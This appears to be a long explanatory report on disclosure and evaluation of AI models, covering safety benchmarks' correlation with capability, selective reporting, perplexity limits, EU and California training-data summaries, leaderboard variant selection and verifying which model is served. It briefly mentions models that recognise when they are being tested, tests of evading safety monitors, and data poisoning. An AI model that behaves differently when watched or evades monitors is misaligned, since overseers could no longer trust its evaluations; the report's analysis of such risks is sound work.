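A safety score may measure something real and still be a poor way to tell safer models from less safe ones. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single "capabilities score" calculated from their results on ordinary benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore make a model bigger and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety.

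The relationship between scores and capability varied by subject. Scores for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to a fixed set of hostile prompts rose strongly with capability. The relationship was much weaker for bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and to have more knowledge useful for weapons.

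A truthfulness score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. More capable models may know more and so make fewer false statements, which is good for their users. But a reader who already knows that a model is more capable would expect a higher truthfulness score and learns little from seeing one. A good result on weapons-related knowledge or sycophancy is more informative, because added capability alone probably wouldn't have produced it.

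The models tested in *Safetywashing* are more than two years old, so the correlations may have changed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted two standard checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, requires tests of the same thing to agree. The second, discriminant validity, requires tests of different things not to agree too closely. A benchmark for honesty fails the second check if it ranks models in the same order as a benchmark for algebra.

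A test can also fail to separate models because it has too few questions. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no dangerous answers in 300 trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% level. More generally, the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the "rule of three". At a failure rate of 1%, a model that answers a million such questions a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

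A model that fails once in 200 tries on average has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the trials must be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. In real use, people trying to misuse a model will search for questions it fails on.

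### Faking, selection and checking

A developer of an unsafe model can claim to take safety seriously as easily as any other developer, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A pass on a public benchmark is harder to fake, but a developer can train the model on the questions, deliberately or through contamination. A pass on a hidden test is even harder to fake, because the developer would have to obtain the questions, influence the grader or build a model that recognizes when someone is testing it.

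Even a good test can reveal little if the developer publishes only passing results. If a developer runs five independent tests as good as the hidden test, which only 20% of unsafe models pass, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe model almost always will. A published pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20% to about 14%, so the reader knows little more than after a pass on the public benchmark, even though the published score is accurate. The same arithmetic applies if a developer tests several variants of a model and reports the best one. Readers can guard against this only if they know how many tests the developer ran, or if someone else chose the tests in advance.

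Faking results or reporting them selectively is riskier for a developer when outsiders can check them. Outsiders might rerun the test or read the stored replies, or a named tester might confirm that the developer has reported all the results. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban will deter a developer only if the developer thinks someone could discover that a statement was misleading.

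### What silence reveals

Readers must also decide what to infer when a developer doesn't publish a result. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that silence should reveal a lot, because companies will end up disclosing everything.

Suppose each developer knows its model's score on a safety test, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five scores are equally common. If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each model has the average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 will then publish, because their models are better than customers assume. Customers will infer that the remaining models score 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 will publish as well. That lowers the average for the rest to 1.5, so developers with a 2 will also publish. Only developers with a 1 will stay silent, and customers will correctly infer their score.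 If developers and customers really behaved this way, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary.

The argument assumes that developers know their scores and that customers know they do. It also assumes that publishing has no downsides, that false claims are impossible, and that everyone agrees on which results are good. Most importantly, it assumes that customers are suspicious when a developer doesn't publish a score. Many of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. A developer may not have run the test, or may worry that publishing the result would help competitors or people who want to build weapons.

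Silence about a result is less informative when developers also withhold results because of secrecy or security concerns. Suppose developers publish a test result for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. The result is then seven times as likely to be missing for an unsafe model as for a safe one (70% versus 10%), so its absence should raise a reader's estimate that a model is unsafe from 20% to 64%. If secrecy and security concerns reduce publication to 40% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, the result is only about 1.3 times as likely to be missing for an unsafe model (80% versus 60%), and the estimate rises only to 25%.

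The theory can fail even when most of its assumptions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A guesser then guessed the number. The sender earned more if the guess was high, and the guesser earned more if it was accurate. Senders reported high numbers but often withheld low ones, which paid off because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Guessers became more skeptical after repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, since the true risk of a model may never become known.

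*Complex Disclosure* (2022) describes a later experiment in which senders had to report their number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complicated one more than half the time, and readers made systematic mistakes. Required disclosure may therefore leave readers poorly informed if the important figure is on page 140 of a 200-page transparency report.

Silence about train-test overlap reveals little about any one company. None of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index earned the point for publishing overlap figures. According to Grossman and Milgrom's argument, the company with the least overlap should have published its figure to stand out. Perhaps it hadn't measured the overlap, or doubted that customers would care. A reader can reasonably trust all 13 companies' benchmark scores a little less, but has no basis for singling one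 out.

### Goodhart's law and the dispute over perplexity

A measure that passes all five tests today may fail them once a regulator or an industry agreement relies on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. In late 2026, the leading AI companies began arguing about a proposal to limit AI development using perplexity, a possible case of Goodhart's law.

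Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it predicts perfectly, its perplexity is 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 when perplexity is 2. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

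Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also supported shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

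Perplexity has advantages as a disclosure. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also reveal changes that a list of scores for each release might obscure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

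On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses to make this point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

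| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

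Comparing companies is even harder because their models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this particular problem. OpenAI uses a held-out sample of its own code, which outsiders can't use to check the results.

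These weaknesses exist even without a limit on perplexity, and Goodhart's law predicts that a limit would add others. Developers now want the lowest perplexity they can get, but under a limit they would want a capable model with a perplexity high enough to be allowed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a model built to give the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

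Developers could also comply honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this too, because that stage has its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used reasoning models with publicly available weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate may overstate a limit's effect because it comes from a period without one, and companies that couldn't lower perplexity would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

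Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They expect that auditors would notice the worst gaming and that companies could then improve the standard. They also warn that developers might discover better training methods while the limit was in force and use them all at once when it ended. Their case for a temporary limit seems reasonable if the aim is to gain time, but Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity to measure how dangerous a finished model is.

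According to Faisal, Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all three than just one, although each could become a target. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures for models that the public can't use.

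## Reporting where training data came from

Developers get training data mainly by downloading public datasets, crawling the web, reusing their users' conversations, licensing private collections, paying people to produce new material, and generating text with other models. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work, users want to know whether it kept their conversations, and customers want to predict where the model will do badly. European and Californian law now requires developers to publish some information about their training data, but most of what they publish is too general for any of these readers.

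### What to disclose about each source

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 20 indicators on training data. For most kinds of source, a company earns a point by naming its five largest sources by volume. Wan and colleagues also award points for details specific to the kind of source.

Public datasets are the easiest to report because they already have names. The best known is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The report also needs to give the version, because Common Crawl releases a new one each time it collects more pages. A publisher that knows which version was used can search it for its own articles.

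Developers that crawl the web themselves earn a point for naming the crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Site owners need the name because they block crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Blocking a crawler doesn't affect pages it has already copied, so a useful disclosure also gives the collection dates and the sites visited.

The Index covers which products supplied user conversations for training and how the company told those products' users. A nurse who pasted a patient's notes into a chatbot would want to know whether the company trains on chats by default and how to opt out.

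Companies license data from owners such as news publishers and online platforms. They can earn a point for disclosing what they paid, but Wan and colleagues note that the public knows little about these contracts, including how much of the money reaches individual writers.

Companies also pay people to write sample answers or choose the better of two replies. The Index gives separate points for disclosing the instructions these workers receive and for disclosing their pay, location and legal protections. Pay reveals more about the company than about the model, but the instructions could reveal a lot about the model. For example, if a company tells workers to prefer confident replies, the model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

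The Index covers where synthetic data came from and why the developer wanted it. The name of the model that generated the data matters because that model's faults can pass to the new model.

The other indicators cover the developer's overall collection methods, how it filtered the data, the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it. IBM earned full marks upstream, including all 20 of these points. A developer can still get a full score without disclosing its sixth-largest source, which may be small but matter a great deal to a court.

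### The EU form and OpenAI's answers

Developers use a standard form to write the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. The form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage of training and applies to open-source models too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, shows how a leading developer fills in the form.

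| Part of the form | What developers must report | OpenAI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, release date, any earlier model it modifies | Released September 3, 2026; not a modified earlier model |
| Size and characteristics | One of three size ranges for each type of data; content; languages; latest collection date | Top range for text, images, audio and video; "multilingual, with strong English coverage"; some data from as late as August 2026 |
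| Public datasets | Names of large ones; a general description of the rest | Common Crawl; the rest described by type |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has commercial licenses, and for what types of data | Ticked "Other"; describes "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | No names |
| Crawled data | Crawler names and behavior, dates, content, most relevant domain names | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; types of site but no domain names |
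| User data | Whether it includes conversations with the model or data from other products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it; information about others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; other models unnamed |
| Other sources | A description | Work by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
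| Processing | How the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Crawler designed to follow robots.txt; filters that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

The biggest gap is in the domain names. Under the Commission's instructions, developers should list the domains, such as "example.com", that rank in the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. OpenAI instead gave categories such as "community and general-interest sites", so a newspaper editor can't tell whether the paper's site is included. The editor could search the paper's server logs for visits from GPTBot, but a visit does not prove that OpenAI trained on the page.

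The form also doesn't require developers to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works. They can say little about licensed data, since the owners of that data already know about the deal. The form has no field for data workers' pay or the instructions they receive. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers answer copyright holders' questions about domains left off the list.

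### A detailed summary, a vague one and the compliance record

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked these summaries since they first appeared. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's grading method. Evaluators answer up to 242 questions about a summary, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions carry more weight. The scores contribute to one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

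A search in January 2026 found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Swiss team filled in every field, marking those that didn't apply. The summary earned full marks for transparency in every section on data sources and processing.

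Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. It earned 4% for transparency on public datasets and nothing on crawled data, and it had no section on user data. Microsoft answered one question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft titled the document "Data Summary" and did not label it as the EU form, so it may not have intended it as one. But it resembled the form closely enough that a copyright holder could easily have mistaken it for the official summary.

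Apertus probably looks slightly better in this comparison than it should. The evaluators did not count questions that didn't apply, and they gave Apertus no usefulness score for crawled data, which suggests that its developers did little or no crawling of their own. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, likewise had few difficult questions to answer. One evaluator graded each summary and the other checked the grades, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The evaluators also didn't compare the summaries with the training data.

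Many more summaries appeared around August 2, 2026, when the EU gained the power to enforce the rule. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most providers using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl had not given the version. Mistral and some others had not named their crawlers, so site owners could not block them by name. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act.

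By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and had graded 64. Only six earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from smaller European organizations. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 received C and D+. The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it believed needed one. This preliminary list includes four models from IBM and two from Writer, the companies with the two highest scores in the Index. IBM may have published the information elsewhere, but a high score in a voluntary index evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will file the standard form.

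The EU has begun to enforce the rule. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary. A vague summary may be harder to penalize than a missing one, but the instruction to list domain names is specific enough to enforce.

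### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers far more developers than SB 53 does. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, with no minimum size, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains, developers must post a "high-level summary" on 12 topics:

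- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or estimate
- the types of data
- whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
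- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* touches on nearly all of these topics in fewer than 300 words. It covers all of the company's systems at once, names no datasets and gives their size as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI writes that its data "may be protected by copyright" and that some of it "may include personal information". The summary dates the start of data collection to about 2018, while OpenAI's EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013. Both dates could be right if the older pages came from someone else's crawl, since OpenAI did not exist in 2013, but neither document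 explains the difference. Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to base their disclosures on the first from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make short, general answers the norm.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. Part of the dispute is over how strictly courts should review it. The company wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with California at this early stage and refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

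xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by November 28. It is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries.

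Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could nullify existing and future disclosure laws. Even if California won, the court might uphold AB 2013 only because the summaries it requires are so general, and companies could still challenge a law that required domain names or dataset versions.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits, privacy and poisoning

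xAI contends that its training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from its complaint. It also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual private dataset or for the proportions in which a developer mixes its data. But neither the EU nor California requires the exact mix, and OpenAI met California's deadline without naming a dataset. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out that xAI is claiming as its own secret personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. The trade-secret objection therefore seems strong against publishing the full recipe and weak against naming large public sources.

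Fear of copyright suits probably explains more of the silence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. The company's legal exposure therefore depended on where it got the books, which a useful data summary would reveal. The settlement came to about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books. At that rate, a disclosure that led lawyers to another 10,000 pirated books could cost a developer $30 million.

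This gives companies a reason to stay silent, but the public has little reason to accept that silence, since authors can't enforce their rights if they don't know who copied their books. The objection is stronger for developers that obtained their data lawfully, because they may still face expensive lawsuits while the law is unsettled. When disclosure is voluntary, the most open company is the easiest to sue. A rule requiring specific disclosures from all developers would reduce that disadvantage. Until there is one, readers can't infer much from a missing source list.

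Copyright holders would prefer to know which individual works were used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed a requirement to tell copyright holders whether their works were in its training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects to a bill that would require developers to identify copyrighted works, on the grounds that the necessary information often doesn't exist. That seems right for most web pages, which carry no reliable record of who owns them, but it is less convincing for books and magazines, which have titles and publishers. Even a court may struggle to get a credible list. In a suit over magazines, Meta identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, and Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes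 the judge calling that number "rather fanciful".

Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data, which may contain medical details, addresses and private messages, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a summary of that data. The Commission expects summaries to help people exercise their data-protection rights by bringing together information about scraped pages and user data. A summary could still do harm if it named a small forum for people with a rare illness, because members' posts might be easy to trace.

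Data poisoning means planting text, such as false dosing advice, that will corrupt a model trained on it. A list of crawled domains could help an attacker choose where to plant it, but a list published after training can only help them target later models. Attackers can already guess that developers use the largest sites, so the risk is greater from listing obscure sites that few people monitor. If a developer crawled five million domains, the top 10% would be 500,000 names, many of them obscure. Letting every company list only the largest 1,000, as small companies already can, would avoid most of this risk and still answer many publishers' questions.

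### Which figures say something about the model

Total size is one of the least informative figures in a data summary. OpenAI selected "more than 10 trillion tokens" for GPT-6 Astra, a range with no upper limit, and other leading developers could probably select the same range. Even an exact total wouldn't show how much of the data was repetitive or low quality.

The share of each language is more useful, especially alongside the total. If two models were each trained on 20 trillion tokens, and Polish made up 0.05% of one model's data and 2% of the other's, the first learned from 10 billion Polish tokens and the second from 400 billion. Both developers could truthfully call their models multilingual, but a hospital in Kraków would have good reason to test the first model's Polish before relying on it. Shares by subject help in the same way, since a model trained on little medical text may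 have gaps that don't show up in a general score. A language's share is only a clue to how well a model handles it, because models can apply what they learn in one language to another, so a direct test in Polish would be better evidence.

The Index has indicators for language and subject shares, but the EU form requires only a description of the languages, and California's 12 topics include neither share. Some developers volunteer more, such as the makers of Bielik, a Polish model, who used an optional field to report that their data included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. Speakers of those languages learn more from that than from OpenAI's phrase "substantial representation across EU official languages".

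Collection dates are also useful because they indicate how current the model's knowledge could be and which published test questions it might have seen. A single statement covering all of OpenAI's systems can't help anyone choose between two of them, although California argues that its summaries help people compare systems and trace possible biases.

On the five tests, data summaries reflect what went into a model better than how it behaves, and current summaries barely distinguish one model from another. A developer can easily leave out an embarrassing source because few outsiders can compare the summary with the data. Dataset versions and domain names would be harder to fake, since outsiders could check some of them against public archives and server logs. Reporting the share of data in each language would distinguish models better.

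## Reporting which model was chosen, tested and released

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because a developer makes many other choices before release. It decides on a design and a training method, saves checkpoints during training, trains several variants of the most promising checkpoint and picks one. Then it chooses the settings and safeguards that customers will get. Readers of a system card need to know about these choices to judge whether the scores describe the model they are using, and whether the developer published only the luckiest of many results.

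### The choices behind a release

A model's architecture is how its parts are arranged, such as whether the model uses all of its weights for every token or only a fraction. Most model cards describe the architecture, which affects cost and speed but by itself reveals little about safety. The training method can reveal more. For instance, if a developer rewarded replies that human raters liked, readers have a reason to look for a test of sycophancy.

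Developers usually make the last choice among several finished candidates. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, these tend to be about equally good overall but better at different tasks, and a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can determine which one the developer chooses. Suppose a developer has two candidates for its hospital model. The first gets 88% of the dosing questions right, but when a prescription is incomplete it guesses a dose 11% of the time. The second gets 86% right and guesses only 4% of the time. Many hospitals would prefer the second. If the developer releases the first and reports only its 88%, hospitals will never learn that a more cautious model was available.

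The EU's AI Act requires developers to explain choices of this kind, though not to the public. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to include the architecture and the number of parameters. Developers must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The clause on design choices, which Springlex's *Annex 11* gives more fully, also covers training methods, the role of the model's parameters and what the model is optimized for. A frank answer would explain why the developer preferred one candidate to another. But the clause doesn't mention rejected candidates or how many there were, so a developer could describe its architecture at length and leave them out.

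Only the AI Office and national regulators can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model get different information, listed in Annex XII, which *EU AI Act* reprints. The list covers the model's intended tasks, use policies, release date and how it works with other software, but not the reasons for its design. The maker of a dosing assistant would therefore learn what the model is for, but not why the developer chose this version.

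### How picking the best variant inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model, each of which would score 1,200 on a perfectly accurate test. The real test has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 1,220, two standard deviations above the true score. Even if the developer reports that score accurately, it will overstate the model's quality by about 20 points.

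| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so a reader who learns that a developer tested "several" can already discount the score somewhat. Knowing the size of the random error matters just as much.

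Testing the winner again on new questions removes the problem. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over, so the winner's second score should average 1,200.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the best one brings some real improvement. Suppose the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score among 27 variants will be about 28 points above the average, with about 14 of those points from real quality and 14 from luck. A reader can't separate the two from the published score alone.

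### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests.

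Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs tested none.

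Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could show that Meta had an opportunity to inflate its results but not how much it gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

Their experiment on the live site is more convincing. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

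Private testing also gave companies more of the public's prompts to learn from. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights had received 30% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve results on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mainly learned what Arena voters like.

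Another, simpler problem with the Llama 4 release was that Meta advertised a score from a version people could not download. In April 2025 it claimed second place on the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, as The Verge reported at the time. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena's organizers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their policies.

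They were less receptive to the study. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that they disputed several of its figures and saw no sense in showing scores for unreleased models, which the public could not try. They also called the simulation flawed, because variants differ and the best may deserve its higher score. But they agreed to work on a fairer way of choosing which models appear in each contest. Since then the Arena has become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the firms it ranks may also be its customers.

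Singh and colleagues had an interest too, since several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. They acknowledge that Cohere's experience there prompted the research. Their main statistical point holds regardless. The organizers are right that people benefit when a company releases the variant they like best, but that doesn't justify including in its score the luck that helped it get chosen. Scoring the winner only on votes cast after the choice would remove that luck. Singh and colleagues instead recommended publishing every score and capping private tests at, for example, three variants at a time. The cap would be a weaker fix, since the best of three equally good variants still gains about 8 points in the example above.

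### The tested model and the one people use

A score can also become outdated when the product changes. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) reports on over 16 million responses from 12 models to more than 12,000 questions, collected during the election. The answers shifted noticeably around model updates and campaign events. The timing can't fully separate those two causes, but in either case a test from July could have been a poor guide to answers in October. A developer that updates a model under the same name should therefore date its scores and identify the version tested.

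Compression can also change a model. Companies often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 400 gigabytes at eight. The smaller copy usually gives similar answers, but small differences may matter when the answer is a drug dose. If a developer tests the larger copy and serves the smaller one, it should publish scores for both.

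Safeguards can change a model's behavior from one request to the next. According to *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organization Forethought, the card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable on June 9, 2026 described a classifier that silently worsened the model's performance when it detected someone using Fable to develop frontier AI. An outside evaluator measuring Fable's skill at AI research could have triggered the classifier and reported a score that was too low. Anthropic disclosed the policy, but users could not tell which replies it had affected. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about the model they are actually running as seriously as their published descriptions of how it ought to behave.

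A dispute before the November 2026 midterm elections shows how much the interface can matter. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions about 63 close races, worded the way people type them into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the sampled October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

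According to a November NPR report, Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, because a chatbot's website can add instructions, warnings or links that programmers have to supply themselves. But if the web results were comparable, the choice of interface doesn't explain an error rate of one in three. Errors in the developer interface matter either way, because other companies use it to build products for voters. Anthropic had reason to expect such questions. It noted in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people ask Claude when, where and how to vote.

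Comparing error rates for the same questions, asked on the same days through both interfaces, would do much to settle the dispute. Gardner's announcement names the products but not the model versions or interfaces, and leaves the full methodology to a later report. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a similar study, identifies the consumer interfaces and accounts its researchers used. Outside testers should disclose these details for the same reason developers should.

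### Checking which model answered

A precise description of a model is of limited use if customers can't tell whether they are getting that model. Many people use a model through another company's servers, and Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest host could save money by substituting a weaker one. Customers might not notice, because the weaker model's replies would often be good enough.

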